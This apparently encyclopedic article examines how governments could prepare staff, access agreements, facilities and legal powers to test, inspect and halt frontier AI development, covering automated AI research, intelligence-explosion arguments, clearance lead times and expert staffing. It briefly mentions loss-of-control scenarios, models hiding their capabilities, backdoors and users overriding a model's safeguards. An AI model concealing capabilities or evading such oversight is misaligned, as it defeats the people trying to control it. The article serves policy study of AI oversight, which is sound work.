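# Standby government capacity for AI emergencies: staff, access, facilities and plans prepared before a warning

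## What an escalation ladder asks of a government

Standby capacity for AI emergencies is the people, agreements, facilities, computing power and plans that a government keeps ready before a warning about a dangerous AI system arrives. With it, officials could act at short notice to test an unreleased model, inspect the company that trained it or stop work on its successor. Governments already prepare similarly for epidemics, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks. The idea is only a few years old for AI and mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models.

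The idea has become more urgent because AI systems have begun to do AI research. Many proposals for dealing with this take the form of an escalation ladder, a set of government responses in order of severity, each triggered by a specified level of evidence or danger. The responses range from reading company reports to severe steps such as inspecting a site, ordering a restriction or halting a training run, the computation (often months long) that produces a model. Carrying out these responses is harder than listing them because it takes engineers, contracts with developers, secure buildings and legal powers, and the most severe responses need far more of all of these.

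### AI systems that do AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, including writing the training code, running experiments, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Its most advanced form is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have achieved this.

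Most of what is known about their progress comes from their own reports. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's newly merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In September it published a broader index, on which Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises; Claude did not work fully on its own in any measured area. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models then rated Claude's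 own role by judging how automated each kind of task was.

OpenAI's self-reported figures show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Yet people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still set the research priorities. If the two companies' figures are taken at face value, AI carries out much of the work at both, while people still choose its direction.

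Some researchers expect this to shorten the time that governments have to react. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case. Its authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it further. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, the computing power that one frontier developer already has could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. In the extreme outcome, called an "intelligence explosion", years of progress would happen in months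 or less.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*. Better software provides more and better artificial researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gain in research effort and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and it accelerates for as long as *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

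Several constraints could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can last three months or more, however clever the researchers are, and some tasks may resist automation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that productivity gains are not yet large enough to start the loop. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over the risks, the timing and whether an explosion is possible at all. The five-week figure is best treated as the result of one set of assumptions, of which the one about computing power is probably the weakest.

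The important quantity for a government is warning time, the time between a credible warning and the point at which a response no longer achieves its purpose. Automated research could shorten it in two ways. Developers first use their best systems in-house, before releasing them, so a great deal of automation could happen before anyone outside notices, which would delay the warning. After a warning, faster progress leaves less time to act. Anthropic describes three futures, and only the one in which progress stalls, which it considers unlikely, gives governments much time to adapt.

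### The 2024 emergency-preparedness paper

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed statement of the problem, examines whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of emergency. In the first, a developer loses control of an AI system that has been speeding up its own development. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and let whoever holds them run it. In the third, a publicly available model helps someone make a biological weapon.

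Their loss-of-control scenario seems less remote now than it did in 2024. A company finds that its new model is accelerating research tenfold. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the leadership refuses because it fears a less careful competitor. Within days to months, the system surpasses the best human scientists. The authors list several ways officials might find out in time: regular interviews with researchers at the leading developers, government tests of models, formal company reports, whistleblowers and monitoring of public sources. They say that in the first 48 hours after detection, the government should halt further development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts.

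Each item on that list depends on work done much earlier. A halt needs a legal basis. Securing the weights requires people who know where the copies are. If the meeting involves classified information, the experts need security clearances, which require background checks. Wasil and colleagues drew much the same lesson. Their ten recommendations included a dedicated emergency unit, formal plans with triggers, regular drills, auditors inside the companies and a clearer division of labour between agencies. For stolen weights, they focused almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can recall a leaked model.

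Two years later Chan and colleagues proposed something close to an escalation ladder, with a wider range of measures that runs from standard reports up to options for pausing particular research workloads. They argued that governments must prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

### An illustrative ladder with five rungs

The ladder below is an illustration, not any government's official policy. It puts the kinds of measures both papers discuss in a single order so that readers can compare what each measure would require of a government.

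| Rung | What officials must physically be able to do | What they must legally be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine monitoring | Read company publications, test released models, talk to company staff | Receive information that companies volunteer and protect their trade secrets |
| 2. Closer reporting | Collect confidential figures from inside each developer, store them safely and judge whether they are plausible | Require the figures, or hold an agreement that promises them |
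| 3. Urgent government testing | Reach an unreleased model within days, with cleared testers, a secure facility and enough computing | Use an agreement or order that covers internal models, and share the results with the agencies that need them |
| 4. On-site verification | Send technical inspectors into offices and data centres to compare logs, hardware and running workloads with the company's account | Enter the premises, see the records and question staff, including those of a separate data-centre operator |
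| 5. Ordered restriction or halt | Identify the right workload, see that it stops, check that it stays stopped and secure the weights | Issue a binding order, enforce it, hear an appeal and lift it |

Every entry in the table also requires a lead agency and a playbook. The lead agency directs the response and settles disputes between departments. The playbook is a written plan that sets out who does what, in what order and under which authority once a trigger is met.

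A made-up case shows how the demands on a government grow. A developer has told nobody that one of its internal models is starting to greatly speed up its research.

Routine monitoring might catch this through luck or persistence. In the United States, much of the work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models and is the industry's main point of contact with the government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models. Neither body needs much legal power at this level, but both need staff whom company researchers will talk to and who understand the significance when an engineer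 mentions that the new model has taken weeks off the team's schedule.

Officials who hear such a remark will want numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest what to ask for: the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, the pace of efficiency gains, how the company divides its spending between human researchers and computing, and any incidents involving internal systems. They also find that existing mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify which indicators to report. To interpret a figure such as Anthropic's 26 per cent, an official has to find out who rated the tasks, ask for the underlying records if the answer is unsatisfactory, and notice if the definition changes from one report to the next.

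If the numbers support the engineer, the government will want to test the model itself, which requires much more than the previous step. It needs an access agreement, a contract or memorandum under which a developer lets officials test its models. It often also needs a reduced-safeguard model, with refusals and filters removed or weakened so that testers can see its full capability. CAISI already does such testing, though only with the companies' consent. It announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards, and that its agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

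Two presidential documents of June 2026 extended the American arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary process for the government to examine certain advanced models before their wider release. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of 5 June, covers national security agencies' adoption of AI and the protection of data centres and AI technology. Neither was written with the made-up case in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order classes a model as a "covered frontier model" because of its cyber capabilities, and the review takes place before the developer shares the model with outside partners. A system that was very good only at AI research, and that its developer never shared, might not meet either condition.

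Tests show what a model can do, but not how many copies the company is running, on what hardware, or whether the version tested is the one in use. On-site verification is meant to answer those questions, and it requires a different kind of official, one who can read the scheduling records of a large computing cluster and recognise a training run in them. Wasil and colleagues used resident inspectors in nuclear safety as their model for auditors inside AI companies. However, nuclear plants are already regulated by law and stay in one place, while AI workloads can move between data centres, some of which may belong to another company that has made no promise to the government.

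The last rung has a partial precedent. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* identifies the legal tool as export control, the law governing the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. So the US government can issue a restriction on a frontier model. But this order covered who could use finished models, which a company can control through its customer accounts. In the made-up case, the danger lies in research under way inside the company, with American staff and no customers.

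Stopping that research could be difficult, as OpenAI's data suggest. On 7 August 2026 the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of possible critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Computing for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers had found other uses for idle chips and were not trying to evade the restriction. A government order to halt one model could have the same effect, and if the order named the model but not the type of work, the automated research might continue on a similar model. Officials would have to define what must stop, inspect activity inside the cluster to confirm that it had stopped, and continue monitoring it.

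The power to order a halt is also open to misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. The legal preparation for a halt therefore has to include the grounds for the order, a route of appeal and the conditions under which work may resume. These are easier to agree on before a particular company is facing an order.

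## Why a ladder without prepared capacity may exist only on paper

Agreeing on the grounds for a halt mostly requires drafting. Other parts of a ladder take longer, because engineers need security clearances and secure test laboratories have to be set up. The case for standby capacity rests on how long those parts take and what happens if a warning arrives before they are ready.

### The lead-time test

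An urgent test, inspection or halt needs several inputs at once, from cleared staff to legal authority. Each has a lead time, which is how long a government takes to obtain it if nothing has been prepared. Officials can work on some inputs at the same time, but can start on others only after an earlier step is complete. US intelligence agencies, for example, start vetting applicants only after making them a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*.

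In project planning, the critical path is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest. Each step can start only when every step it depends on is finished, so its finishing day is the latest of their finishing days plus its own duration. A government can carry out a response only if the last step finishes within the warning time. Speeding up a step off the critical path doesn't make the response ready sooner. For example, if vetting takes seven months and the contracts are signed in the meantime, signing them in half the time still leaves the government waiting for vetting.

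The delays in bringing in staff, at least, are fairly well documented. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. It puts a Secret clearance at several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence at six months to over a year. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that the fastest 90 per cent of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114 days, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Some firms must also go through a review of foreign ownership before doing classified work, and ExecutiveGov's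 *MITRE Study* reports that these reviews can routinely run past 40 weeks.

These times may come down. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency claims that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But the agency's new vetting software is more than eight years behind schedule and is now expected in 2028 (IANS, *US security clearances stuck in limbo*), so its forecasts deserve some caution. Even if background checks were instant, the rest of the hiring process would still take months.

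Preparation replaces a lead time with an activation time, the time needed to bring an input into use once it is ready. The Institute for Law & AI found that setting up a new standing contract for AI specialists generally takes several months or more, but that once the contract exists, an agency can order work under it within weeks, or one to two months at worst. A contract that delivers experts in five weeks is still too slow for an emergency with three weeks' warning, which is why the institute also proposes "zero-hour" arrangements that keep experts on retainer.

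### Fourteen days to test, inspect and stop

Suppose a developer tells officials that an internal system now leads most of its AI research. The officials want to test the system, check the company's account on site and, if the findings are bad enough, pause one training run, all within 14 days.

The fourteen-day deadline is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Wasil and colleagues thought a government might have only "days or weeks" to respond effectively to an AI emergency. A similar period came up in a less demanding setting, the voluntary pre-release review that the White House was drafting in May 2026. Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some AI companies preferred about fourteen days and that one draft allowed up to 90.

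The table compares three governments. One starts from scratch and has to hire and clear its own testers. Another improvises by borrowing cleared staff from other agencies and granting temporary clearances. The prepared government already has a team, an access agreement and a draft order. Asterisks mark assumptions; the hiring and clearance times come from the figures above.

| Step | From scratch | Improvising | Prepared |
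|---|---|---|---|
| Put one official in charge | 3 days* | 3 days* | 1 day* |
| Assemble cleared testers and inspectors | About 297 days (3 months to hire, 206 days to clear) | 5 days* | 2 days* |
| Agree access to the model and the site | 10 days* | 10 days* | 2 days* |
| Test the model and inspect the site, side by side | 5 days* | 5 days* | 5 days* |
| Decide and issue the order | 3 days* | 3 days* | 1 day* |
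| Confirm that the run has stopped | 2 days* | 2 days* | 2 days* |
| Total along the critical path | About 310 days | 23 days | 11 days |

Officials assemble the staff and negotiate access at the same time, so only the slower of those two steps counts towards the total.

The government that starts from scratch misses the deadline by almost ten months, and it would still miss it under any reasonable change to the assumptions. Even if hiring and vetting overlapped completely, the clearances alone would take nearly 15 times as long as the whole response is supposed to take.

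Whether the improvising government responds in time depends on the assumptions. Temporary clearances can save time. Homeland Security News Wire notes that in January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for up to six months, so that incoming officials could start work before their investigations finished. With such clearances, the government misses the deadline by nine days. If the developer also grants access immediately, the total falls to 18 days and the test results arrive on day 13, leaving officials one day to act on them. With a month's warning, the government could complete the whole response without any preparation.

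The argument for preparing capacity in advance is strongest when a warning leaves little time to act or the developer is reluctant to cooperate. It should be less convincing to anyone who expects automated research to speed up slowly and developers to stay cooperative.

The table also makes two assumptions that favor the two unprepared governments. The first is that they have a secure facility with spare computing, although *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) describes shortages of classified computing that delay or end federal AI projects. The second is that they already have the legal power to enter the site and hold the run. Creating such a power through ordinary US rulemaking can take two to three years from proposal to final rule, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington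 think tank. California, for example, has no such power. In November 2026, its administration published a report that proposed letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, but the legislature would have to approve this, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Lack of preparation also lowers the quality of testing, because testers who first encounter a model in an emergency will rely on the company to explain it. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official described earlier government testing as "a lot of hand holding" by AI companies. That reliance may be tolerable in a routine evaluation, but it is much less so when the test is meant to check the company's own account.

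### The chance that everything works

The prepared government's 11-day figure holds only if everything it prepared works when needed, and some of it may fail. For example, the access agreement might turn out to exclude internal models, or the only inspector who understood the cluster might already have left.

Suppose the response needs six inputs, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working. The chance that all six work is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Six officials could each truthfully report that their input is 90 per cent likely to work, even though the response as a whole would fail almost half the time. For the response to have a 90 per cent chance of working, each input would need about a 98 per cent chance.

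Backups are probably the easier way to make the whole set of inputs reliable. If every input has an independent backup, such as a second cleared team or a second test site, and each original and each backup works 90 per cent of the time, then each input fails only once in a hundred cases. The whole set then works about 94 per cent of the time.

In practice, several inputs may rely on the same budget or the same few people, so they tend to work or fail together. This can raise the chance that everything works, though never above 90 per cent in this example, because the response cannot be more reliable than its least reliable input. But one budget cut can also disable most of the response.

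The calculation matters only if the inputs are indispensable. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) collected scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each scenario, they asked whether a competent government could put a given capability together in time without specific preparation, and whether the response would fail without that capability. All but one of the 13 capabilities they rated generally needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90 per cent chance of working, again assuming independence, all of them would work only 28 per cent of the time.

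This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, rated each capability at most twice and covered only 13 of the 65 on their list. They say they treat the results as tentative. The difference between types of crisis is perhaps more informative than the totals. The researchers judged that existing institutions could supply several capabilities at short notice for biological and cyber scenarios, but that much less was available for loss of control, the category closest to runaway AI research.

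### Threats that a government cannot carry out

Prepared capacity also matters before any emergency. A ladder is partly a threat, and developers will discount a threat they think the government cannot carry out.

A company asked to hold a training run can weigh the cost of complying against the expected penalty for refusing, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that officials can detect the refusal and act on it. In an invented example, the delay would cost the company $100 million and the penalty would be $150 million. If the chance of enforcement is 90 per cent, the expected penalty is $135 million and complying is cheaper. If it is 53 per cent, the expected penalty is about $80 million, and a company that cared only about money would refuse. Real companies also care about their reputations and their staff, but a lower chance of enforcement should still make them more likely to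 refuse.

Competition makes a lack of prepared capacity more damaging. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Anthropic's current safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. Anthropic cannot send inspectors into OpenAI, so such a promise depends on someone else being able to check. A government that can verify a pause therefore makes voluntary restraint easier, even if it never orders a halt. Likewise, China would have little reason to hold back its own developers in exchange for an American halt that Washington could not demonstrate.

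The order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models on 12 June 2026 complicates this argument. It came three days after the company released one of them, Fable 5, to the public, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and disabled access to the most powerful version of Fable. No inspectors were involved. Mondaq describes the government's new pre-release review as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A developer might well hand over a model for testing because it fears losing its foreign customers, even if it doubts that officials could find a hidden training run.

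The credibility argument therefore applies only to some threats. Governments without inspectors or test facilities can still credibly threaten punishments they can impose from outside, but they cannot credibly threaten to catch a company that falsely claims to have stopped a run.

The same episode also illustrates the risk of having only mild and extreme tools. Officials may wait too long because the extreme order seems disproportionate to the evidence, or issue it because a polite letter seems too weak. Egan and colleagues similarly argue that a well-practised response would stop individual setbacks from causing a panic that sets American AI back by years. The Fable order followed reports that users could override the model's safeguards. A test team with standing access might have checked those reports within days and supported a narrower remedy. This is speculation, and officials might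 have issued the same order even with a full set of alternatives available.

### Can governments improvise instead?

Governments do sometimes move very fast. In March 2020, the CARES Act, the main US economic response to COVID-19, went from opening negotiations in Congress to the president's signature in slightly over a week, as Egan and colleagues recount. A sceptic could reasonably ask why an AI emergency would be different.

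In 2020, Congress needed only to agree on a text. Its members were already in office, with staff, voting rules and fast-track procedures that they had used before. An AI emergency may also require an agreed text, and Congress could perhaps produce one within a fortnight if it were frightened enough. But agreement will not produce people who can read a cluster's scheduling records, or give them a month of practice with the developer's systems.

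Some responses that look improvised were prepared in advance. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered US civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days. It could do so because a 2014 law had already created the power to issue such orders for the government's own systems. That power did not extend to private companies' networks.

Governments that had to build relationships during a crisis have managed it, but late. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, the response networks took shape only once the crisis was under way. Whether that is too late depends on the warning time. Governments have time to learn during a financial crisis that unfolds over a year, but not in two weeks.

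Britain's experience with COVID-19 supports a different objection, that governments may prepare diligently for the wrong thing. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this omission made the response ineffective. American planning was similarly narrow. Of the 15 national scenarios planners used in the 2000s to decide which emergency capabilities the country needed, 12 involved terrorism.

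A government that prepared only for a leading American company reporting its own model would be making the same mistake. To avoid this, Mengesha and colleagues propose preparing functions that are useful across many scenarios. In their pilot, bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. Engineers with security clearances and a clear chain of command would also be useful whether the problem was runaway research, stolen weights or a cyberattack. The objection applies more strongly to the test software, which may be out of date within a model generation or two.

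Plans also become outdated, and an outdated plan can be worse than none if it leads officials to believe the problem is under control. The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantive revision. The lead-time test offers some protection because each step must list a number of days that someone has measured in a rehearsal. A plan full of unchecked estimates should count as unprepared.

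The worry that officials will use whatever they have ready is harder to answer. Governments have abused standing powers before, and a team that can enter a data centre on two days' notice can do so for bad reasons as easily as good ones. But legal limits are a better safeguard than being unprepared, which does nothing to prevent blunt orders that require only existing legal powers and a signature, such as the one Anthropic received. California's proposal includes several limits: officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, developers could go to court, and the order would end once the danger had passed. Chan and colleagues also want safeguards on governments' own use of AI to be developed alongside emergency planning.

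### Which rungs need the preparation

A signed order is enough when the recipient can comply without help and outsiders can see whether it has complied. An order to cut off customers' access to a model meets both conditions, since users notice within minutes that the model is gone. The president can also do a lot by signature in other areas, because declaring a national emergency gives access to more than 130 dormant statutory powers. The case for standby capacity is therefore weak for restrictions on released models, though better evidence would help target those restrictions.

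The argument for preparing capacity in advance is also weak for routine monitoring, which officials can build up gradually. But monitoring affects every higher step of the ladder, because earlier detection gives officials more warning. In the 14-day scenario, learning of the problem nine days sooner would have let the improvising government meet its deadline. The argument is moderately strong for closer reporting. Officials can demand figures quickly if they have the authority, but they need analysts who can tell whether the answers make sense.

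Urgent testing depends heavily on the developer's cooperation. If the company is willing and its staff help, testers could plausibly improvise a test within two weeks. If the company negotiates over every condition, only an agreement signed beforehand will give the testers access in time.

The argument is most convincing for on-site verification, which has the longest lead times and the greatest need for independence. Because of that need, a government cannot borrow its inspectors from the company under inspection.

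Ordering a halt may take only a signature if the law allows it, but even a willing company has to be able to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a single centralised project to build human-level AI should operate, recommends setting danger thresholds in advance and appointing one person who can carry out a pause at a staff member's request. Confirming that the run has stopped, and that the same research has not moved to another model, takes the same inspectors and access as on-site verification. A government without them has to rely on the company's word that the halt happened.

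## Technical staff: permanent teams, clearances and reserves of outside experts

Most people who could inspect an AI developer already work for one. Frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, whereas CAISI had just over 20 staff in 2025, according to a surge-capacity study by the Institute for Law & AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that year. A government can hire more of these people or arrange in advance to borrow them, but it will probably have to do both, because borrowed experts need officials who can direct them and judge their work.

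### The skills an inspection needs

The study sorts AI security experts into eight groups. The table's middle column summarises what each group does in a crisis. The right-hand column applies these groups to a made-up case in which a developer's internal model is speeding up its research.

| Group of experts | Work in a crisis | Use in the made-up case |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Understand and control how a model behaves | Judge whether the model is hiding what it can do |
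| Model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Stress-test models and analyse failures | Run the urgent test |
| Multi-agent interactions | Study what happens when several models work together | Assess a research team made up of many copies of one model |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Track computing use, roll systems back or shut them down | Read the cluster's records and confirm a halt |
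| Adversarial defence | Protect model weights and remove backdoors | Secure the weights while work is on hold |
| Application-layer security | Block attacks that reach a model through its users or software | Check who can reach the model from outside |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated data and verify where it came from | Check that the company's logs are genuine |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Compare security controls with official standards | Set the conditions for restarting |

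The researchers also wrote seven crisis scenarios, ranging from stolen model weights to a hidden backdoor in software that defends the power grid, and listed the experts each would require. Model evaluators appear on all seven lists, safety researchers on six, hardware and monitoring engineers on four, and application-security specialists on none. By that count, a government that could fund only one permanent team should start with evaluators, which is roughly what the United States and Britain have done.

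However, none of the seven scenarios involves a developer whose own system is accelerating its research, and the companies in them are mostly victims or partners. Inspecting an unwilling developer depends on people who can read a cluster's records, so it would need more hardware and monitoring engineers than the scenarios suggest.

The typology leaves out threat assessment, which means judging who might exploit a dangerous system and how much harm would follow. Intelligence analysts and specialists in fields such as biology and cyber operations do this work, and they have to make sense of what the AI engineers tell them. Government officials and other practitioners told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that people with expertise in both AI and a second field are exceedingly rare. Specialists from different fields can learn to understand one another, but the researchers warn that this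 typically takes far longer than a crisis lasts. One interviewee said the US cyber agencies also have too few people who can manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity.

### Permanent teams in Washington and London

CAISI's small staff includes specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and one of the study's interviewees called it the US government's leading group for assessing AI. UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025, around five times CAISI's total. Both figures are over a year old, and the two bodies may count staff differently, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The UK government has less legal power than the US government over the leading developers, most of which are American.

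A team of 20 can do useful work in normal times, as CAISI's more than 40 evaluations show, but an emergency would stretch it badly. If ten people covered a crisis full-time, around the clock, each eight-hour shift would have about three people, with nobody to cover days off. The other ten would have to continue routine testing of every other developer, when officials would especially want to know whether those companies had the same problem.

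Other parts of the US government have relevant staff, including the Energy Department's national laboratories, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, but nobody seems to know how many. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the Defense Department had significant trouble identifying its own AI workforce, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy learned from its interviews that no comprehensive database of cleared AI security specialists exists. The institute's cheapest recommendation is that each agency make a list. These lists would need frequent updating because staff leave. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and some had resigned or taken buyouts by the following year.

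CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

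Burns had the kind of background that a testing body needs in a director, but it tied him to a company that the government was fighting. If those officials were right, ethics rules had little to do with his departure, and he would have lost the job even if he had sold all his shares. Other researchers at frontier companies may conclude that a government job can end for reasons they cannot control.

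In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally, according to the Hindustan Times. That preserves most of its value in an emergency, but researchers who care about publishing now have one less reason to join.

### From recruitment to useful work

An American engineer who runs training clusters for a cloud company might be willing to help inspect an AI developer, but the government would first have to find her. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and evaluate such people quickly. In a crisis, several agencies could compete for her without knowing it.

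The agency that finds her then needs a hiring authority, which is a legal route into government employment. Ordinary federal recruitment involves public postings and formal examination of candidates, so the agency would look for a faster route that skips them. The route it chooses affects what work she may do, who pays her and how long she can stay.

Pay is a serious obstacle to recruiting permanent staff. Federal pay for outside experts had a maximum base rate of about $163,000 a year in 2025, while top frontier researchers can earn seven or even eight figures. The gap matters much less for a few weeks' service, particularly if the expert's employer keeps paying them.

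The ethics review is likely to be harder. Criminal law forbids federal employees to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Technology companies often pay their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares over several years. Under federal rules, such a promise can create a conflict of interest as soon as the company makes it, before the employee owns any shares. Few people would sell their holdings for two weeks of work, even where the terms allowed it.

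Government service can also limit an expert's later work. Former employees may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part as officials, if the government has a stake in it. Some employers interpret this rule very cautiously. MIT's lawyers, for example, advise that staff who work on a matter for the government cannot work on it after returning to the university.

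The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that a Top Secret security clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence generally takes at least six months, and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours, colleagues and past employers, and a first Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000. An interim clearance is quicker, but some agencies restrict what its holder may do so heavily that it is of little use.

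Many good candidates will never get a security clearance. Non-citizens are ineligible, although they can sometimes get limited access. They received 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Past drug use can disqualify citizens, and agencies apply the common guidelines inconsistently. Experts told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Even someone with a valid clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it.

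A clearance doesn't entitle its holder to see everything at that level. The engineer would also have to need the particular information for her work, and some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information, requires further approval. She would then have to learn the government's test software and the inspection team's procedures. An expert who has built clusters for ten years may need only days for this, but those days count toward the fourteen.

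Before a crisis, a government can hire an engineer, get her a security clearance and train her, then keep her on "zero-hour" status, working her normal job until she is needed. But a contractor needs a new clearance if her access to classified information has been inactive for more than 24 months, and her knowledge of the tools would probably become outdated sooner. The ethics review is the one step that officials cannot finish in advance, because whether she has a conflict of interest depends on which company the crisis involves.

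### Ways to borrow experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared several ways of bringing in outside experts. The table lists the main ones, and the last row shows the institute's proposed reserve corps. The times exclude security clearance.

| Route | Who is eligible | Time from a standing start | Main limit in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel exchange under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Excludes companies, and the lender can end the loan at any time |
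| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Possibly short, though internal reviews can slow it | Appointees may not do the work of regular staff |
| "Critical hiring need" appointment | Anyone | Possibly days or a couple of weeks | Lasts 30 days, with one 30-day extension |
| Standing contract | Staff of the contracted organisations | Several months to set up, then usually weeks per order | Contractors may not take government decisions |
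| National AI Reserve Corps (proposed) | Cleared experts from all sectors | Depends on creating the corps | Members would still face conflict-of-interest rules |

Personnel exchanges suit university AI labs and independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The lender can keep paying its employee, so the expert may cost the government nothing. But each exchange requires an agreement between the agency and the lender, and legal review alone might take two weeks or more if the agency is negotiating with many new partners at once. Signing the agreements beforehand removes that delay, but the lender still has the right to withdraw, and a university whose own systems are under attack will want its security researchers back.

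Agencies can appoint company engineers as experts or consultants, and the engineers may waive their federal pay and keep drawing their usual salary. But appointees may not fill in during staff shortages or do work that the agency's regular employees perform. CAISI's employees already test models, so CAISI might struggle to bring in more testers this way. In general, an agency has less scope to enlarge a permanent team through these appointments when the team already covers more of the necessary skills.

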